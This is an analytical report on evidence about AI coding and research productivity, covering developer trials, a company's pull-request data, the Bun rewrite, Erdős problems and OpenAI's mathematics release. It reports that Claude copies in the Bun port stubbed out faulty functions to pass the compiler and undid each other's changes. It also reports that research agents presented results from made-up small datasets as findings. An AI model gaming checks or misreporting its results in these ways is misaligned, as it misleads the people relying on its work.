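In an early and much-quoted study between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do tasks on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. These developers knew their code very well, and the models they used are long out of date.

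METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less. Neither result rules out a small slowdown, since the intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

The true saving was probably larger. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that some developers declined to take part or kept some of their work out of the trial. Suppose a developer's tasks would all take equally long without AI, and AI saves 60% of the time on half of them and nothing on the rest. It saves her 30% of her time overall. But if she enters only the second half because she won't risk having to do the first half unaided, the trial will find no saving. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers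 up by late 2025, but that the trial couldn't show by how much. METR is redesigning the study. Such trials get harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people will agree to work without it.

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's first trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025, though among different people. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had judged their own speed before.

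### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

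The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after first using an AI tool, then adjusted for the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. If a new user's output rises by 50% while those colleagues' output rises by 20%, the researchers estimate that AI multiplied the user's output by 1.5/1.2, or 1.25.

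Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use the company had reached by April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later, as developers used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods, which compare new users only with people who hadn't started yet, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. They think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

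The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pull requests to meet a numerical target. Longer hours account for at most a fifth of the gain. New features per developer rose 2.1-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, but the researchers couldn't tell how many of those fixes repaired faults that AI had introduced.

The AI itself was cheap. In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If AI multiplied output by 1.46, about 14 of the 44.3 pull requests were extra, at roughly $61 each. An hour of an engineer's time might cost as much, so the main expense was paying people to read the code.

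The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to about 21%. Because volume also grew, roughly four times as many pull requests as before got no written comment from a person, and about nine times as many got no human review.

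Even so, the usual signs of quality barely moved. The company merged 85% of pull requests, compared with 91% before, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. But the merge rate is a poor guide to quality when reviewers become less strict. Suppose 12% of pull requests contain a serious fault, and careful reviewers reject three quarters of these and accept everything else. They merge 91% of pull requests, and about 3% of what they merge is faulty. If 20% contain a serious fault and hurried reviewers reject only 45% of these, they still merge 91%, but about 12% of what they merge is faulty.

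Reversals are better evidence, since someone has to notice a fault before undoing the change. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, though it may have declined in ways that take longer to appear, such as code becoming harder to maintain. That seems fair, especially as maintainers in an earlier METR study would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed automatic tests.

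The company was also an unusually favourable case because it put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new projects. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in parts of the codebase created since 2022, but in older parts the gain was 12% and not statistically significant.

People review open-source code less closely as it becomes more plentiful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined merged pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of those without traceable AI use, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor, so it came largely from a few very productive people. The review rate for what the study calls fleet operators, presumably people who run many agents, fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers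 also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code, whether or not the code had traceable AI use.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) looked at open-source pull requests that people made with AI and found that 79% of the merged ones had received no review or comment from anyone else. Projects approved AI-assisted work faster and with less scrutiny when it came from contributors with little stake in the code than when it came from core members. Some of this may be sensible, since a small change to a hobby project hardly needs a second reader. But merged code now gets less human checking than it used to, so counts of merged code from different years aren't comparable.

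### From code to downloads

Merged code may never reach users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of AI use with data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched developers who had started using AI with similar ones who hadn't and compared what happened next.

Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of code changes) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total gain to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But MIT Sloan reports that developers who used AI started only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. The number of new apps in four app marketplaces rose moderately, while total usage didn't rise.

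Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to human bottlenecks later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, slightly lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assumed for the whole economy. We can use this value in Jones and Tonetti's formula, assuming that coding and the rest of the work have equal weight. Making coding 2.8 times as productive then raises output by 24% if nobody changes tasks, and by 52% if people move freely to the work that AI doesn't speed up. The measured gain of 30% is between the two.

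This is the best evidence in the section that something other than execution limits productivity, but it doesn't show that the limit is judgement. Testing, reviewing, packaging and dealing with users could also hold up a release. Commits are a weak measure of work, because an agent may save its changes more often than a person does.

The usage result should be interpreted even more cautiously. People have limited time to spend on their phones, so a thousand good new apps might take users from older apps without raising total usage. Programs that a company writes for its own staff may also never appear in an app store. Flat usage is still a reason not to treat the number of new apps as a measure of value.

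### Half a million lines with a ready-made check

The port of Bun from the programming language Zig to another, Rust, shows what a very good check can do. Bun is a program that runs code written in JavaScript and TypeScript, two related languages. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, which requires programmers to release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes before the program runs.

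In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using an early version of Claude Fable 5 to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun in 11 days. He estimates that a small team would have needed a year, though he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. If that means three engineers working 230 days each, the port took about one sixty-third as much human time. He also says he would never have spent that year on a rewrite, so the time saved overstates the gain in value, as with the dashboard in METR's survey example.

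He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express the Zig code's patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a guide. Other copies of Claude worked out when the program could safely release each piece of memory. After a trial on three files, he ran about 50 automated workflows one after another, with up to 64 copies working at once. In each workflow, one copy made a change, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw only the change and none of the reasoning behind it, so they were less likely to repeat the first copy's mistakes.

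At its peak the system wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute, none of which worked yet. The compiler then listed roughly 16,000 errors, which the copies divided among themselves. Some copies got the code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty ones instead of fixing them, until Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds. Copies had also disrupted one another's work with commands that undid or hid changes, so he forbade those commands.

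The decisive check was Bun's own test suite, with about a million assertions, each specifying something the program must do. The tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked whether Bun itself was written in Zig or Rust. An empty function might satisfy the compiler but would fail any test that needed it. In effect, the old program already defined how the new one should behave, so nobody had to judge each of a million lines by eye. Two days after the first full run on the build servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. All six versions, for different operating systems and processors, eventually passed.

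A system that has to pass tests might weaken them. In a Hacker News thread started by the user xiphias2, Sumner wrote that nobody had deleted a test file or removed an assertion from an existing test. But he also said that the team had added five inactive tests to record known bugs in the port that the old tests, which contained a million assertions, didn't cover.

The port also didn't yet give Bun all of Rust's protection. Vanek, in *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*, cites a count of 13,000 "unsafe" blocks, where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's memory checks. These result from translating the old program closely, and Sumner planned to reduce them gradually. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* adds that after the merge the team completed 11 rounds of AI security review, acted on the findings, and began continuously testing parts of the program with automatically generated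 inputs.

Sumner reported that Claude Code had run on the Rust version of Bun since June 2026 and that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) confirmed that his own copy of Claude Code contained the new version. Prisma (2026), a company that sells software hosting, had memory leaks and lost database connections with the old version. In its tests, the Rust version fixed both problems. Prisma has an interest in praising Bun because it sells a service that runs on it, but it also had good reason to find out whether the new version worked.

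Human judgement still mattered a great deal. Sumner decided that the port was worth doing, chose to translate everything at once, noticed when the copies were cheating and changed their instructions. But he made a few dozen such decisions, while the copies made thousands of changes. Few software projects start with such a complete description of the right result.

### Open problems and a proof checker

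Mathematics offers a stricter test, because a proof checker accepts practically no wrong proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems from the work of the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of more than 1,200 Erdős problems, picked ones he thought were both important and hard. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. People only have to check that the Lean statement matches the original problem.

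Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, gave five models one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other four models solved none. Epoch AI then tried further attempts with Astra, larger budgets and different set-ups, and reached five solved problems in total:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
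| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. The successful attempts in the table cost at most about $5,400 in total, so more than 97% of the money went to failed attempts. When success is rare, the price of a solution depends mostly on how much is spent on problems the model can't solve.

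Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time. It made two to five attempts on most of the other 63 problems, 172 in all, and every one failed. A few failures on one problem don't prove much, since a model with a 30% chance of success would still fail five times in a row about one time in six. But if Astra had had even a 2% chance on each of the 172 attempts, it would have had about a 97% chance of solving at least one problem. A few more attempts would therefore be unlikely to help with most of these problems, even though checking the answers takes almost no effort.

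The check may undercount Astra's successes, because Astra had to write each proof in Lean as well as find it. Putting a proof into Lean can take a great deal of work, even when checking it afterwards takes little. An AI proof of another Erdős result, on distances between points, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a deep earlier result that the Lean library lacked.

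By 29 October 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, by people or AI. Mathematical results that OpenAI released that month had settled many of them at once. A newer model evidently solved problems that Astra's extra attempts had not, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed enough about the budget per problem for an exact comparison.

### Seven hundred manuscripts at once

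OpenAI published that release of 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. An unreleased model produced most of the work. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results, so about one problem in eleven led to published work. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most expensive chatbot service.

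By late November, about 42% of the release's main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Mathematicians have to check the rest by reading them. If each of the 372 groups has one main result, about 216 lack a Lean proof. If an expert needed two weeks to check each one, checking them all would take 432 weeks, or about nine working years, for results that took the model the equivalent of 650 hours.

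OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The mistake invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* lists faults in proofs, statements, assumptions and citations among the reasons. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that its own audit found the errors, but Infobae credits outside experts.

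Three withdrawals out of 722 don't establish a low error rate, because nobody has checked all the others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable and some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the part that has no Lean proof. The sign error also shows that one mistake can spread through a large body of connected work when nobody checks the first result before the model builds on it.

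Finding the interesting results takes time as well. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Another mathematician, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found even the 40-page list of summaries overwhelming. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, which would have taken the company little effort and given readers a reliable place to start.

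Some papers were also very hard to follow. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague found the solution to one of his favourite problems unintelligible. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him. But quality varied. Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the release began a new era in mathematics.

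A Lean proof wouldn't solve all of these problems, because it can show that a theorem follows from its assumptions, but not whether the theorem matters, who had the idea first or what other mathematicians can learn from the argument. Before the October release, OpenAI had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in which the company explains that its staff helped to write the papers and put the proofs into Lean, and takes responsibility for their correctness. Even so, Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reported complaints about the academic rigour of those ten results.

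The model behind the October release may also have chosen some of its own problems. Several mathematicians suspected this because some of the questions were very specialised or went against what experts believed, and they doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer when Scientific American asked. If the mathematicians are right, Buzzard's seven relevant manuscripts out of thirty would be an early, very rough measure of how well the model chooses research questions. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model failed to solve, which would also show how much selection lies behind the published results.

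First Proof is a project in which mathematicians set AI systems research problems. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates that the models together solved about eight problems in the first round. They also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". Wrong answers that look convincing take a reader nearly as much time as right ones, and Litt found the models' mistakes harder to read than students' because the models would bury a crucial error in a tedious calculation or cite a known theorem as if it were stronger than it is.

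The burden of checking proofs may shrink as models get better at writing formal ones. OpenAI said that its model spent 88 hours on a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours formalising and verifying it. If that ratio became normal, leaving a proof unchecked would save only about a sixth of the time. A company that still published hundreds of unchecked results would then be leaving human readers to do checking it could have done itself.

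### How the cost of checking sorts these results

More of the extra output usually becomes useful where checking takes little effort. The clearest success is the Bun port, in which tests could reject a bad change without taking up anyone's time. Mathematicians can trust a Lean proof of a correctly stated theorem on the day it appears, while manuscripts without one are waiting for specialists to check them. Ordinary software falls in between. Tests catch many faults, but people still have to decide whether a change is sensible and whether anyone wants it, and a 180% gain in coding became a 30% gain in releases.

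The Erdős problems only partly fit this pattern. The check on their solutions is the most reliable of all and takes almost no resources to run, but Astra solved only five of the 68, probably because most of the others were blind spots for it.

The company that He and colleagues studied is an exception in the other direction. Careful human review is expensive, and the company increased its output by doing less of it per change, with no visible fall in quality. Perhaps much of the old review caught little, the AI reviewers were good enough to replace it, or the damage takes more than a few months to show. The records aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and how far other companies could cut human review depends heavily on the answer.

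Better checks on the code wouldn't have raised app usage, because they wouldn't have given people more time to use the apps. To raise usage, developers would have had to build things people wanted more than what they already had.

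## Whether fast, cheap AI speeds up AI research

Most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research comes from the AI companies, which decide what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes these releases as patchy and voluntary.

### Eight times as much code

Kwa estimates a researcher uplift of 2.83 at Anthropic from the eightfold rise in merged code per person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reported the rise, says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality.

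The estimate assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI and that σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work, is 1. It should depend less on σ than the value of a given gain in coding speed does, because Kwa starts from the amount of code people produced, which also reflects how they chose to spend their time.

Suppose extra code is a poor replacement for other work. Researchers who can code faster will then spend less time coding and more on everything else. If they still produce eight times as much code, their coding must have become far more than eight times as fast, which frees a lot of time. If extra code is a good replacement, they will spend most of their day on it, and a smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the eightfold output. In symbols, if M is the growth in code output, g the gain in coding speed and U researcher uplift, then

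M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

With M at 8, Kwa gets these results:

| σ | Gain in coding speed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The results are this close together partly by luck. The value of σ makes little difference when code output has grown by about e², or 7.4 times, and Anthropic's figure is close to that. If output had grown fiftyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.7 with σ at 0.5 and 13.5 with σ at 2.

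The share of time spent on coding before AI matters much more. Kwa set it at one half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. With σ at 1, a share of one third would give an uplift of 2, and a share of 70% would give 4.3.

The calculation also gives some evidence about σ. If code couldn't replace other work at all, faster coding could at most double code output, so an eightfold increase would be impossible. A σ of 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, would mean that Anthropic's researchers now spend only 3.5% of their time coding. Kwa finds this implausible and concludes that σ is at least 0.5. However, that conclusion assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. If useful code has only quadrupled, a σ of 0.3 would mean that coding is 16 times as fast and takes 13% of researchers' time, which is quite possible.

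Kwa gives several reasons why the true uplift may be below 2.83. One is that AI probably speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. In his example, researchers had split their coding time equally between the two, and AI made low-stakes code 23 times as fast to write but high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. Uplift then falls to about 2.5.

AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines on tasks they did with AI as on tasks they did without it. If Anthropic's code now needs 1.83 times as many lines as before to do the same thing, the middle of that wide range, then useful output has grown about 4.4-fold and uplift is roughly 1.8 to 2.1.

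Some of the new code may be barely useful. Kwa has seen people at METR use AI to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check, which nobody would have done by hand. Researchers may also spend too much time coding with AI because they enjoy it.

Kwa's central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he thinks a figure below 2 is unlikely. His colleague Nate Rush gives the objections more weight. Rush argues that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. Taking the square root gives an uplift of about 1.6. But if AI also makes the rest of researchers' work 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.83 becomes 3.2.

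Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and concluded that it was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic framed the questions.

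### From researcher uplift to research speed-up

Greenblatt's rough rule, which Kwa uses to convert researcher uplift into research speed-up, also covers computing power:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45

Under this rule, doubling researcher uplift makes research 1.46 times as fast, and doubling computing power makes it 1.37 times as fast. The table applies the rule to the different estimates, with computing power unchanged.

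| Estimate | Researcher uplift | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Rush's objections | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Allowing for wordy code | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.4 to 1.5 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Eightfold code at full value | 2.83 | 1.77 |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 | 2.1 |
| Greenblatt's original proposal | 10 | 3.5 |

Anthropic's own assessments are consistent with the first four rows. In April 2026 it reported that AI was well short of doubling the pace of its progress in a sustained way, and that the gains were mainly in engineering. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company's research was significantly faster, but the company still didn't believe the pace had doubled. Both are self-assessments, and Kwa couldn't assess the April one because Anthropic hadn't published its method. METR later estimated about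 a doubling, but for well-specified tasks, where weak judgement does the least harm.

More computing power would add to the gains from AI labour. Kwa estimates that computing power grows threefold a year, which makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year under Greenblatt's rule. If computing power grew eightfold in two years and researcher uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast, but AI labour would account for only a factor of two.

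Greenblatt's rule assumes that more labour can always make up for some of a shortage of chips, which nobody has established. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a study that used price changes to estimate how well the two replace each other, but its findings were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies could randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more they could achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

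Choosing experiments well matters because they use so much of the computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on the final training of its models. The rest went on experiments and other training runs that didn't directly produce a released model. Copies of an AI could therefore save or waste a company a lot of money, depending on how well they choose experiments.

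### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five current or former researchers at leading AI companies considered an extreme scenario in which 30 AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has that employee's abilities but thinks 30 times as fast, so the company has 900 times as much labour. Its computing power for experiments keeps growing at the usual pace, and running the copies uses none of it.

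The researchers estimated how quickly the company would make progress that would otherwise take several years, and how much faster experiments would go if the copies spent more time designing them.

| Researcher | Progress | Implied speed-up | Gain from better-designed experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years' worth in 2, and 10 in 4 or 5 | 1.5, then 2 to 2.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 5 years' worth in 18 months | 3.3 | Less than from fixing all bugs |
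| 3 | 60 years' worth in 3 | 20 | 2 to 4 times |
| 4 | 3 years' worth in 0.3, and 10 in 3 or 4 | 10, then 2.5 to 3.3 | 2 to 5 times |
| 5 | 3 years' worth in 1, and 10 in 1 or 2 | 3, then 5 to 10 | 10 to 15% |

Most of them thought the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. One said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips.

Forethought's discount for parallel work implies that 30 times as many copies supply 7.7 times as much labour. If each copy is also 30 times as fast, total labour rises 231-fold. Greenblatt's rule raises that figure to the power 0.55, which gives a speed-up of about 20. Only one of the five researchers expected that. If the other four are right, scarce chips hold research back more than the rule implies.

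This evidence is weak. Forethought found the researchers through its interviewers' contacts and thinks they represent people who expect fairly fast progress. The interviews took place in March 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

The last column bears most directly on judgement, and the researchers disagreed widely about it. One thought that choosing experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do". If so, an AI company's copies need only competent judgement, and the remaining gains can come from speed. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than all the others, in which case choosing well matters a great deal. The imaginary copies were as good at choosing experiments as the people they replaced, so an AI with worse judgement would presumably speed up research by less than these estimates.

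The interviews also gave some support to the idea that fast AI copies could run many more cheap, small experiments, since writing the code is often the slowest part. But one researcher shared Ruthenis's concern that results on small models may not carry over to large ones. For instance, training on human feedback helped GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might have done nothing for the much smaller GPT-1 and GPT-2.

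### Whether the gains feed on themselves

Even a modest speed-up could matter a lot if each better model makes the next improvement easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when this would make progress keep getting faster without more people or chips.

They measure AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. In their calculation, a more capable model adds to research effort, which makes algorithms more efficient, and more efficient algorithms make the next model more capable. They assume that 1% more research effort eventually brings 1% more algorithmic efficiency, because both have grown about threefold a year. Data on past models suggest that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. One extra point will therefore lead to another if it raises research effort by about 15% (1 ÷ 0.065).

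Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point actually added about 9%, if AI gave researchers no uplift in February 2025 and a fourfold uplift by 2026, as Anthropic's staff reported.

They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also describes people's productivity, while the 15% threshold applies to all research effort, including the computing power for experiments. If researchers become four times as productive, Greenblatt's rule implies that research goes 2.1 times as fast, a gain of about 5% per point. If they become 2.83 times as productive, the gain is about 4% per point.

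Feedback can matter even below the threshold. At 9% per point, each extra point leads to about 0.6 of another, which leads to about a third of a point more, and so on. An improvement worth one point, perhaps from better chips, would end up worth about 2.4 points at 9%, and about 1.5 at 5%. The extra gains shrink each round, so progress gets a boost but doesn't keep accelerating by itself.

The threshold is as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues also cite research that puts the growth in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year. With that figure, their formula gives a threshold of about 7%, which is below their estimate of 9%. Another study they cite puts the growth at 2.5-fold a year, which raises the threshold to about 18%.

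The estimate is also an average over a period when AI's usefulness was rising quickly. Code output per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Cunningham and colleagues also quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing devoted to running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. This is evidence that OpenAI found such work increasingly worth the computing power, but it doesn't show how much the work added.

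Poor judgement could stop an acceleration in AI research after it has started. If AI can improve only one of the processes needed to train a model, Amdahl's law limits the total gain, and further improvements to that process eventually add almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking the work takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new models, where checking takes a lot of resources.

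Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR, call the calibration a very loose first draft. They don't find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Who decides what to try next

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, treats coding and research taste as separate quantities in its forecasting model. An AI in the model can therefore become an excellent programmer while people still choose the experiments. The companies' figures are mostly about coding.

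Anthropic found that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026, but this figure mostly measures how automated the work is, not Claude's judgement. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its records for July and grouped them into several hundred types. It then used its own model, Claude, to investigate how people and AI did each type of task, and a separate Claude model to rate how automated it was.

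Even when Claude leads the work, the person supervising it may have decided that it was worth doing. According to Mint, an AI at the highest level of the scale would identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and build, test and release the solution. Anthropic places none of the measured work at that level.

The index doesn't measure speed either. Research would go 1.35 times as fast if the 26% were a share of people's time, Claude needed no supervision, and everything else took as long as before. The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with most of the other work, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

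Anthropic has tested judgement more directly, using 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had chosen an unproductive next step. Claude models were given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude model, which was told how the session ended, then decided whether the human's or the AI's choice was better. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

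The researchers had chosen badly in all of these cases, which made them easier to beat. When Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments at which the person had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model that wins 64% of the bad-choice comparisons and 20% of the good-choice ones will do better than people overall only if people choose badly more than two thirds of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is still evidence that this kind of judgement is improving, though the judge was also a Claude model.

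Claude is much stronger when it has a fixed goal. In another of Anthropic's tests, models rewrite the training program for a small AI to make the program run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the figures don't apply to real training runs, but the comparison between models and people is fair.

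Anthropic argues that such skills will take AI research a long way even if Claude never acquires good taste. It says that great ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something bigger, finding out what breaks and fixing it. This is close to Greenblatt's first premise. Anthropic knows the work well, but it also sells the AI that does it. It admits that code review has become a bottleneck and that its staff now have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue, so choosing among them has become more important.

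### Two papers that their human rivals rejected

The best independent test of whole research projects is by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the research questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, additional money for chips and full access to the web. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the results as they would any conference submission.

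The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed. Reviewers confidently scored one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents started with research directions much like those the human authors had chosen, but tested them on small datasets that the agents had made up or picked by hand. They then presented the negative results as real findings, even though the tests were too small to support them.

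More speed or money would probably not have saved these projects. Both agents spent less than half of their model budget, despite instructions to use the rest. They rushed through their first exploration in a few hours, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They also finished hours early, with papers that didn't meet their own standard. Greenblatt makes up for poor judgement by having AI do a project much more thoroughly, but these agents didn't recognise that they needed to be more thorough.

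The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents' own review process never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded to the criticism by adding caveats to their existing findings instead of designing better experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own coding tool and saw nearly all the same failures. But the study covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. The failures were clear enough that bias is unlikely to explain them, but they provide little evidence of how often a newer model would fail. Stronger models have since come out, and the researchers plan to test some of them.

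### Research that comes with a score

Agents have done far better on research where someone else has defined success. In Anthropic's experiment, nine agents worked on the safety problem of how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents closed 97%. However, Anthropic says that people chose the problem and designed the scoring, and that the result didn't transfer cleanly to models of the size it sells.

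*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tried a similar approach on ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information. Two of the three researchers work with Anthropic, so the evidence comes partly from the company itself. For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and received a score. It could then see what the other agents had tried and build on their code.

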